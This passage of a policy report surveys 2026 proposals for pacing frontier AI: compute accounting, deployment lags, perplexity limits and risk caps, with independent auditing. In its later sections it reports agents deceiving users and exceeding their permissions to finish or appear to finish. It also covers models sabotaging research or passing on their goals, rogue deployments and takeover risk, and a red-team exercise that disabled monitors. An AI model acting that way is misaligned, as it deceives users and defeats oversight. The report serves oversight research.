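The first and third jobs could change category if their purpose changed. If the company used weapons tests to compare two ways of training its next model, the tests would support capabilities research. If it trained a new model on spreadsheet tasks for the add-in, that training would also count as capabilities research. An auditor therefore can't classify a job from its code alone and needs to know what the company does with the results.

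The fourth job shows a limit of any rule based on compute. A single experiment that uses little compute could lead to a much better algorithm, and a cap would not prevent that experiment. Dean and Larsen's approach relies on most ideas needing larger experiments before a company can tell whether they work.

### Does every form of pacing need this accounting?

Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing needs VCAD, except extreme measures such as switching off the chips. A rule that slows AI development has to reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. A ban on "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read, would do the second. Rules about safeguards also need a way to restrict companies that don't comply, such as stopping their large training runs. In each case, auditors have to check that they can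 see all of the company's compute and that the company follows the rule when using it.

The August option that limits AI research to older models supports Lifland's argument, even though the rule doesn't mention compute. Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), call this rule a deployment lag in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. To check a nine-month lag, auditors would have to know which model each internal job used, separate internal jobs from customers' jobs, and confirm that the company's log of jobs covered all its chips.

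But auditors could skip much of the rest of VCAD. The rule doesn't depend on how much compute a job uses, so they wouldn't need conversion ratios, an estimate of idle compute or published shares. If the lag applied to all internal use, not just AI research, they wouldn't have to decide which jobs improve capabilities. If it also applied to the models that customers use, they wouldn't have to separate internal from external jobs.

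The argument for a complete log of compute is strong, but the argument for the classified totals is weaker. Lifland considers the public disclosures less necessary than the verified records behind them. This suggests that companies could start building the log now, before anyone agrees on a definition of capabilities work, because it would be useful under almost any rule governments later chose.

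### How accurate the figures could be

The main weakness of VCAD is that a company might leave some compute out of its records or put it in the wrong category.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong incentive to make their figures look better. They argue that with additional auditing measures, the error could stay at about 6% even under significant pressure of this kind. No company had yet run such a system, so this estimate comes from reasoning and can't be compared with results from actual audits.

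How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If the error is 6% of the capabilities figure, a company that reported 15% might be using 15.9%. In Gan's equation from the previous section, with compute growing 2.2 times a year, that difference would shorten a 12-month delay by about two weeks.

If the 6% error is a share of all the company's compute, the true share could be 21%, and the delay would fall to about nine months. The same error would weaken a tighter limit more. A company limited to 5% could be using 11%, which would cut the delay from about 24 months to 15. A regulator could allow for this by setting a lower limit, but at 5% there is little room to do so.

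Random mistakes are probably the easier part of the problem. If auditors checked 1,000 jobs, chosen at random in proportion to compute, and found 5% in the wrong category, the true rate would probably be between 3.5% and 6.5%. They could then correct the total. But the sample would only cover jobs in the log, and its accuracy would depend on the auditors judging correctly what each job was for.

Auditors could check the total in a company's compute log against its chip purchases and cloud contracts. They could also compare it with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute each of five leading developers uses, which can differ a lot from how much it owns because some developers rent most of their chips. Outside estimates are too rough to settle a dispute over a few percentage points, but a large gap between an estimate and the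 log would give auditors a reason to ask questions.

### Who could do the auditing

Lifland wants independent auditors, but the government could do the audits itself. It doesn't depend on AI companies for income, and Congress could give it the power to demand records. But it would need to hire people who can tell safety experiments from capabilities experiments, and AI companies are competing for the same people. Companies might also worry about what else officials would do with a detailed record of their research.

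Independent firms could build up this expertise and use it at several companies. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compares such auditors to financial accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Accounting firms have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit usually pay them. AI auditing already has a version of this problem. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI tokens that OpenAI paid for.

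California has passed a bill, SB 813, that would have the state certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could help establish which verifiers are competent, but 2028 is late for a cap that Dean and Larsen want to begin in January 2027. Certification also wouldn't on its own solve the problem of who pays the auditors. One solution would be to collect a fee from every frontier company and let a public body assign the auditors.

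Another option is to place outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators would monitor measurements including how the company allocates compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" one of his principles for AI legislation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

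Embedded evaluators are well placed to classify research because they can ask the researchers what an experiment is for and see what happens to the results. But they may adopt the company's point of view after months of working alongside its staff. Using several organisations, as Anthropic plans to, should reduce that risk, and so would rotating evaluators between companies.

Whoever runs the checks will have to use AI tools for some of the work, because a large company runs far more jobs than people could read through, and AI agents are launching a growing number of them. But auditors shouldn't rely on a company's own model for the final judgment about its logs. They could choose a different model, test it on jobs that people had already classified, and have people review the largest and most doubtful cases.

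Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is less of a problem for compute accounting than for safety testing, because an auditor can count chip-hours without knowing what a model can do. However, new kinds of research will keep making uses of compute harder to classify.

The most practical arrangement is probably an independent firm with staff inside each company, AI tools to sort the logs, and a government that can act when a company refuses to cooperate. It could start with companies' existing records. Checking compliance with a treaty between rival countries would be much harder, because neither side would trust the other's logs. The technical tools for that aren't ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville),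 a self-described non-expert. Without those tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Auditors need the most detail about the work that companies most want to keep secret. The log of a research job points to its code and datasets, and a series of these logs could reveal how a company trains its models. A leak from an auditor who works with several companies could be especially damaging because it could expose all of them. Companies could limit the risk by having auditors work on company computers and take away only their conclusions, but auditors would then find it harder to get a second opinion on a difficult case.

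The public reports would reveal much less, because they would give shares of compute and describe only non-capabilities projects. Still, competitors might infer from a sudden rise in the capabilities share that a company had started a large training run. Publishing every three months instead of every two weeks would make such a rise harder to spot, but outsiders would also take longer to notice that the company had exceeded a limit.

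Customers would lose some privacy too. The log would include transcripts of their conversations unless they have an agreement that the company keeps no data. An auditor would rarely need to read them, since the main questions are whether the request came from a real customer and whether the company later trained on it. An AI tool could read a transcript and pass on only its category. Where no transcript exists, auditors would have to rely on the account, the model and the number of tokens, which protects the customer but gives auditors less evidence.

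### What companies had disclosed by December 2026

No frontier company appears to have adopted VCAD by early December, less than a month after Lifland proposed it. Anthropic had come closest when it published an estimate on 17 September of how it had allocated compute between 13 and 20 July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI.

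The 6% is close to the share at Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, which uses 68% of its compute for research, including 4 percentage points for non-capabilities work. VCAD's category is a little narrower, though. Anthropic's figures were its own estimates for a single week, whereas VCAD calls for regular reports that outsiders have checked. Anthropic said it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing.

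Anthropic has also disclosed some of this information to investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The filing divides that sum between research and serving customers. US securities law makes companies liable for false statements in such filings, so they are already the kind of channel Dean and Larsen want to use. But this split can't show whether a company is complying with a cap, because it counts safety research together with capabilities research.

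Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire safety auditors, whose job is different from checking compute use. None of the five published commitments mentions compute, and, as Stan reported, they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

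## Limits on which models may be trained or used for AI research

The third August option from the AI Futures Project would slow companies down by making them do their research with weaker AI, without requiring them to give up any chips. The project's best guess at the rule was that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. Newer models could still serve customers, and human researchers could continue as before. The most extreme version would ban all AI from AI research.

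The group also described a variant with a fixed capability ceiling, under which no model above a set level could do AI research, however old it was. Regulators could set the level using a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. A fixed ceiling would stop the AI that researchers may use from improving, whereas the nine-month rule lets it improve as newer models reach the required age. The group thought a single country could maintain only a fairly high ceiling, presumably because foreign companies would eventually pass a low one.

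### Three models under the nine-month rule

Suppose a company finishes Model A on 1 January 2027 and then builds B, C and D in turn. Researchers using its previous model, from March 2026, need nine months to build a new one. They need eight months with A, four with B and one with C. These speeds are hypothetical, but they follow the usual picture of an intelligence explosion. The example assumes the company's stock of chips stays the same.

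| Model | Finished without the rule | Finished under the rule | Company's researchers may use it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2027 | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| B | September 2027 | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| C | January 2028 | June 2028 | March 2029 |
| D | February 2028 | mid-October 2028 | mid-July 2029 |

B arrives only a month late, because the 2026 model is almost as useful to researchers as A. C takes eight months instead of four, because the company has to build it with A. D takes four and a half months instead of one, because the researchers have to use A for the first month and B for the rest. They can't use C until the following March.

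So the rule slows developers only a little while AI models are improving slowly, but much more once nine months of progress makes a large difference. The group expected the rule to appeal to people who doubt that rapid recursive self-improvement will happen, because if they are right, it will hardly slow anyone down.

If the ceiling were set at A's level, B would arrive on time, in September 2027, but every later model would take eight months, so D would arrive in January 2029. The delay would keep growing for as long as the ceiling stayed in place.

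Under the nine-month rule, the company could sell B to the public in October 2027, nine months before its own researchers could use it. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond to new models. At present, companies usually have the better models before the public does. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart of Anthropic's models to estimate that the internal models were on average about five points ahead on a capability index from late February to late September 2026.

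Under this rule, however, a company could start using B for research after nine months without ever releasing it. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes closing this gap by requiring at least 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research.

The group also saw a direct safety benefit in keeping the newest models out of AI research. A model that does this research might sabotage it or train the next model to share its goals. The restriction delays the point at which a model doing the research is capable enough to do either.

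### Shorter waiting periods

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much shorter version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic itself would experiment with a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this was far too short to matter.

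*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Using the same model, Lifland estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Because all of these estimates depend on the same model, their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

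The delay can be longer than the wait because the company has to wait again with each new model. It is still short because, as Gould and Bostock point out, the company continues its research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In the example above, a two-month wait would delay D by a little under three months, compared with eight and a half months under the nine-month rule.

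Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make many small improvements and argue that none of them was significant. To prevent this, annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a new model must wait if it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger the rule.

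### When training ends, and what happens during the wait

A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post objected to the nine-month rule, saying that the end of training is hard to define and that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned.

The first problem arises because companies keep training a model after the initial large run, and often keep updating it after release. If the nine months were counted from the end of the large run, a company could spend the whole period improving the model and then use what was effectively a new one. If the count started after the last change, even a small fix would restart the nine months.

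annawang's proposal starts the clock when the company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The company may continue training that model, but each new version needs its own hash and its own wait. This gives auditors a definite date to check. It is also strict about small fixes, although an auditor could allow early use of one named version in an emergency. That strictness is tolerable with waits of 10 to 90 days, the range annawang has in mind. With a wait of nine months, researchers might spend most of a year using a model with a known fault.

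elifland and romeo mention a definition that avoids the problem. Companies could use any model that is no more capable than the ones they had nine months ago. A repaired version of an old model would then be fine, and so would a new model that was safer but no more capable. However, regulators would have to measure capability, and companies might try to game the tests.

The second objection is harder to answer. Customers would still use the new models, and the August post suggests exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring. Patel also argues that public use would help developers improve alignment. But a model that behaves well when it answers customers may behave differently when it can edit the company's training code, and the rule would postpone the company's experience with new models in that role. By October 2028, the company in the example would have finished D while its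 researchers were still working with B. If the government then lifted the rule, they would move two generations ahead at once, from B to D.

The exemptions would also make enforcement harder. Auditors would have to decide whether an AI was helping with capabilities research or with safety research, much as they would under a compute cap. The group thought this was doable with some practice, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Alternatively, companies could use newer models for safety research, but only on compute set aside for published work.

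### Caps and lags compared

elifland and romeo compared the two approaches on 24 November. They judged compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and said they might well change their minds. They considered the choice close enough that if one policy was much more feasible politically, people should support that one. Leaving feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately, while a lag has better long-term and structural effects.

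The earlier example helps show why a combination might work well. Under Gan's equation, a 15% cap would make each new model take about twice as long to build. The table lists the months needed for each model, again assuming a constant stock of chips.

| Model | No limit | Nine-month lag | 15% cap | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 8 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| D | 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 8 |
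| Total | 13 | 21.5 | 27 | 39 |

The cap adds most of its time before the company finishes B, and the lag adds most of its time afterwards, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra months are worth more. Together they delay D by 26 months, slightly more than the sum of their separate delays. With a growing stock of chips, the cap would slow later models less than the table shows, which makes the lag more useful as a second limit.

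The totals depend heavily on the hypothetical speeds, so they don't show that a cap gains more time than a lag. The published estimates aren't directly comparable either. Dean and Larsen expected a 15% cap to gain about a year, while Lifland's estimate of 3.5 to 5 months was for a wait of only 60 to 90 days.

### Hubinger's case for blocking internal use

elifland and romeo published their comparison quickly because it bore on a recent post by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Hubinger would rather pace AI by blocking internal deployment than by moving compute away from capabilities research. He mostly discusses this as part of a regime based on risk assessments, whereas elifland and romeo considered each policy on its own.

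A nine-month lag applies to every new model, including the safe ones. In a risk-based regime, a company could use a new model as soon as it had shown that the risk was acceptable, while a dangerous model might have to wait much longer than nine months. Blocking internal use also targets the point at which a model gains access to the company's systems and can influence its successor. Under a compute cap, a company can still use its most capable and least understood model for all the research the cap allows.

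In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to relying only on blocking dangerous deployments. A company's researchers would keep discovering better algorithms, which someone could steal and use to build a dangerous model elsewhere. The block might also come too late. Westover compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

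These objections apply less to a fixed lag, which affects research before anyone has identified a dangerous model. But the problem of stolen algorithms remains, because human researchers and older models would still make discoveries.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

The proposals so far restrict how a company does its research. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested limiting the models that research produces. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

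Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

Suppose a model gave the next four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.83 equally likely tokens. The natural logarithm of the perplexity, 1.04, is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. A better model that gave all four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

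KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its own models on its internal source code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so much of the improvement probably comes from the few that are difficult.

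Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse, because models will be more aware of being tested. He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

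A perplexity limit has an advantage over a limit on training compute. If a company finds a way to train the same model with half the chips, the compute limit becomes less effective, but the perplexity limit still stops the company at the same point, whether humans or AIs did the research.

### Four difficulties with the metric

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the four difficulties Pachocki named with perplexity limits, then adds others.

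Scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.9, the second will have 0.6, so a common limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Measuring log-perplexity per character instead of per token would remove the difference in this example. Companies would also need a shared set of test texts that none of them had trained on. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could create one fairly easily.

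Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do. A regulator can't tell from a score of 0.7 whether the model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. It's also hard to judge how much room for improvement remains, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried by either problem, because both affect when to set a limit, and the three think AI development should slow down now.

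The remaining difficulty, which is more serious, is that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. After that, companies use post-training to teach the model to reason, write software and act as an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

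Pretraining has since improved quickly, with a large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a limit would have more effect now. But Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for a company to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher with post-training alone. That AI could then probably find ways to build smarter AI despite the limit.

They also worry that companies could game the metric. A very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some tokens in the test a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this, but a company could make subtler changes to the training data or to how the model divides up text. It might also train the model to predict several tokens at once for reasons unrelated to the limit. Auditors would then have to decide whether the score still meant the same thing.

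Even so, Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple version of the limit would be good, though not as good as other pacing proposals. In that version, companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They expect that auditors would catch the worst gaming and that companies could improve the standard over time. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would judge compliance, but Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party should.

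### Software overhang

Their other main concern is software overhang, a stock of better methods that researchers have found but companies haven't yet used. Suppose a limit postpones a company's next large training run by a year, and during that year its researchers learn to get the same result with a quarter of the compute. When the limit ends, the company can use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have required four times as many, and it might recover much of the lost year in a single run.

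The methods could also leak from the company before the limit ends. A foreign company that stole them, or an American company that broke the rule, could use them immediately, and the limit would then slow only the companies that obeyed it.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had recently delayed some training. Lifland expects little from postponing a pretraining run while other research continues, because of overhang. Overhang is also one reason annawang's proposal delays the internal use of a model rather than the training of the next one.

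According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an overhang leads to a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or fails, and developers can then get most of the way back to where they would have been without it. Regulators can prevent the first condition by raising the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues argue that even if both conditions hold, an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

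Other forms of pacing create overhangs too. A compute cap leaves a company with many chips that it could switch back to research, and a deployment lag leaves it with finished models that its researchers haven't used. Some overhangs could spread more easily than others, because a thief can copy an algorithm or a model's weights but not a data centre. A compute cap also leaves fewer new methods to steal.

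Larsen and colleagues would support a perplexity limit much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. The added restriction would reduce the overhang, but a regulator could not enforce it just by testing finished models. Auditors would again have to look inside the company and decide which experiments counted as pretraining research.

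## Limits on the risk a company may run

The fourth August option from the AI Futures Project would cap each company's estimated risk of causing a catastrophe over a coming period. Compute shares, waiting periods and perplexity scores are only proxies for danger, so a company could comply with rules based on any of them while running a model that was about to escape its control. The group saw a cap on risk as the ideal, though it would need more preparation than the other options.

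### How the limit would work

The government would appoint several independent assessors and require companies to give them the same access that employees have. Testing only the finished model wouldn't be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's hack of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

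Each assessor would estimate a company's risk for a specific future period, such as the next month. The estimates have to be made in advance because it would be too late for a regulator to tighten the rules after an AI takeover. They also have to cover the whole company, since its models and algorithms could change during the period.

The group calls this approach safety-case-based. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity stays below a stated level of risk. For example, a company might argue that its newest model can't sabotage research unnoticed, because a second model reads its reasoning and has caught every planted attempt. The assessors would look for gaps, such as an internal tool that the second model doesn't monitor.

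The regulator would combine the estimates in a weighted average. Suppose three assessors have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and estimate a company's risk for the next month at 0.4%, 1% and 3%. The average is 1.1%, so the company would break a 1% limit. If the third assessor had estimated 2%, the average would be 0.9% and the company would comply. The weights would be the same for every company, so officials couldn't give the harshest assessor more influence over a company they disliked.

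Everyone would also have to agree on what they were estimating. AI takeover would probably happen in steps, and the group found it hard to say which step should count. Governments might lose the power to intervene long before a late step, such as a billion deaths. The group thought an early step, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre, was more promising, but still vague and perhaps harder to agree on. Ideally, the group wanted separate limits for several levels of harm, from catastrophe to extinction.

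Companies could also agree on a limit among themselves. If rivals trusted the same assessors, each could lower its risk a little in return for the others doing the same. The group thought this would be very fragile, because a single company breaking the agreement could lead all of them to start racing again.

### Where 1% a month comes from

The group illustrated the limit with an example in which assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The assessors think the regime could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The group said that with three frontier companies, this works out to roughly 1% risk per company per month.

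Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one takeover is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42,

or about 42%. On the same arithmetic, the 75% risk at full speed is about 2.5% per company per month, so the limit would require each company to reduce its monthly risk by about 60%.

These inputs are unmeasured judgements that the group offered "for the sake of example". It said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

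The example also uses the length of a full-speed takeoff, although companies that had to stay under the limit would probably take longer. If they took an extra year, about as much time as the group thinks the US could gain on its own, the total would be 90 company-months. The total risk at 1% a month would then be 60%, and the limit would have to fall to about 0.57% a month to keep the total risk at 40%. A fourth company reaching the frontier would have a similar effect.

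| Situation | Company-months | Total risk at 1% a month | Monthly limit for a 40% total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three companies, 18 months | 54 | 42% | 0.94% |
| Four companies, 18 months | 72 | 52% | 0.71% |
| Three companies, 30 months | 90 | 60% | 0.57% |

So slowing down doesn't reduce the total risk unless it also makes each month safer. A regulator who cared about the total would have to revise the monthly limit whenever the number of companies or the expected length of takeoff changed. A limit for the whole takeoff would avoid this, but assessors would then have to forecast risk over years.

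The risk doesn't have to be the same every month. The group expected the early stages of takeoff to be less dangerous. If so, the maximum monthly risk could be higher than the average. If each company ran a monthly risk of 0.5% for the first nine months and 1.5% for the next nine, the total would still be 42%.

The calculation assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If all three shared a hidden flaw that would cause a takeover either at all of them in the same month or at none, the total risk over 18 months would be only 17%. The actual total is probably between the two figures, since the companies use similar methods. But assessors could easily miss a flaw that all three companies had missed, and then the monthly estimates would be too low for all of them.

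Even if the numbers were right, 1% a month is a lot of risk. The group compared it with the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures, one in a billion per aircraft flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. The AI failure could also permanently disempower humanity. The group admitted that its threshold was "enormously high" in this sense.

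It also suggested that companies might find it extremely difficult to keep the risk down to even 1% during an intelligence explosion. They might need plans for what to do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if they caught a model trying to get unmonitored access to the data centre. The assessors would have to believe that the company would follow those plans when doing so was expensive.

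### Why the group prefers it to a compute cap

A compute cap applies equally to all capabilities research. Under a 15% cap, a company gains nothing by choosing a training method that is safer but ten times less efficient, and it falls behind any rival that uses the more efficient one. A risk limit would reward the safer method, because the company could keep working when a more reckless competitor had to stop. Companies would also have a reason to agree to use such methods, since that would lower each company's risk estimate.

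A risk limit also allows a more specific response to problems than a cap does. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor its own goals, a cap wouldn't stop the company from using that model for research. Under a risk limit, the assessors would presumably raise their risk estimates until the company withdrew the model and found a way to prevent a repeat. The group expected companies to spend more on monitoring for the same reason, and to give a named person the authority to shut a model down.

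A risk limit should also slow companies at a better time than a constant cap, which causes most of its delay early in takeoff. It would hardly constrain a company while its models were weak, and would slow it most when they became dangerous. Since the limit would allow safe models, researchers would also have longer to use them for safety work.

### The group's own doubts

All these advantages depend on the estimates being roughly right. The group acknowledged that the regime needs competent assessors and a government that takes their numbers seriously. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can produce such numbers yet. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, says the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to seize power. Cotra also thinks it is hard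 to put an upper limit on the risk even over a few months, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce far more capable systems. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing evidence before they start auditing safety cases.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This is a useful precedent for working through scenarios. But while an insurer can learn a lot from estimating what an attack would cost, a risk limit depends on the probability of a disaster, which Cotra thinks nobody can pin down.

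Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates, and the group thought it would be difficult to build an institution that could resist that pressure. It worried that a poor version of the regime could crowd out rules that are harder to game, such as a compute cap, which a company can evade only by hiding chips or mislabelling jobs. To get around a risk limit, a company would only have to persuade a few people to lower a risk estimate from 1.2% to 0.9%.

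The same vagueness could help a hostile government punish a company it disliked. A compute cap applies equally to every frontier company, and if officials let one of them cheat, the evidence is fairly clear. Risk estimates depend on judgement, so a company that officials wanted to punish would struggle to prove that its estimate was biased. The US government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer had already targeted one company at a time.

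Even with honest assessors, monthly risk estimates would give companies more reason to fund better monitoring, which lowers the next month's estimate, than to fund research into how models form goals, which might take two years to produce results. The estimates might also leave out the harm that a rival with no safeguards could do with a stolen model.

### What outside assessors can do now

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot of this kind of assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

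METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were much worse at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or went beyond what users had allowed in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

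To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes. Since the best models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, METR judged that it would be very hard for them to get past the monitors.

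METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

A regulator could learn a lot from this, but couldn't compare it with a 1% limit, because METR gave no numerical estimate of risk. The AI Futures Project noted this in August and said its regime would need such estimates. An assessor might produce one by multiplying several probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that agents start a rogue deployment next month, a 10% chance that it survives, and a 5% chance that a surviving one leads to takeover. The risk is then 0.1%, well under the limit. If each probability should be three times as high, the risk is 2.7%, which is over the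 limit.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to checking a safety case. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

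The August proposal would let Anthropic pass in a case like this, because the assessors' estimate decides the outcome. A stricter regulator might require the company to make the case for safety itself, so a weak argument would count against it even if the model was probably safe. The difference could soon matter more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

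### What deeper access adds

In October, Anthropic began to carry out its plan for embedded evaluators by giving a METR team employee-like access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

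Under the arrangement, METR soon estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, during which they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic paid METR nothing apart from free use of its models.

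Access gave METR better information than the public had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

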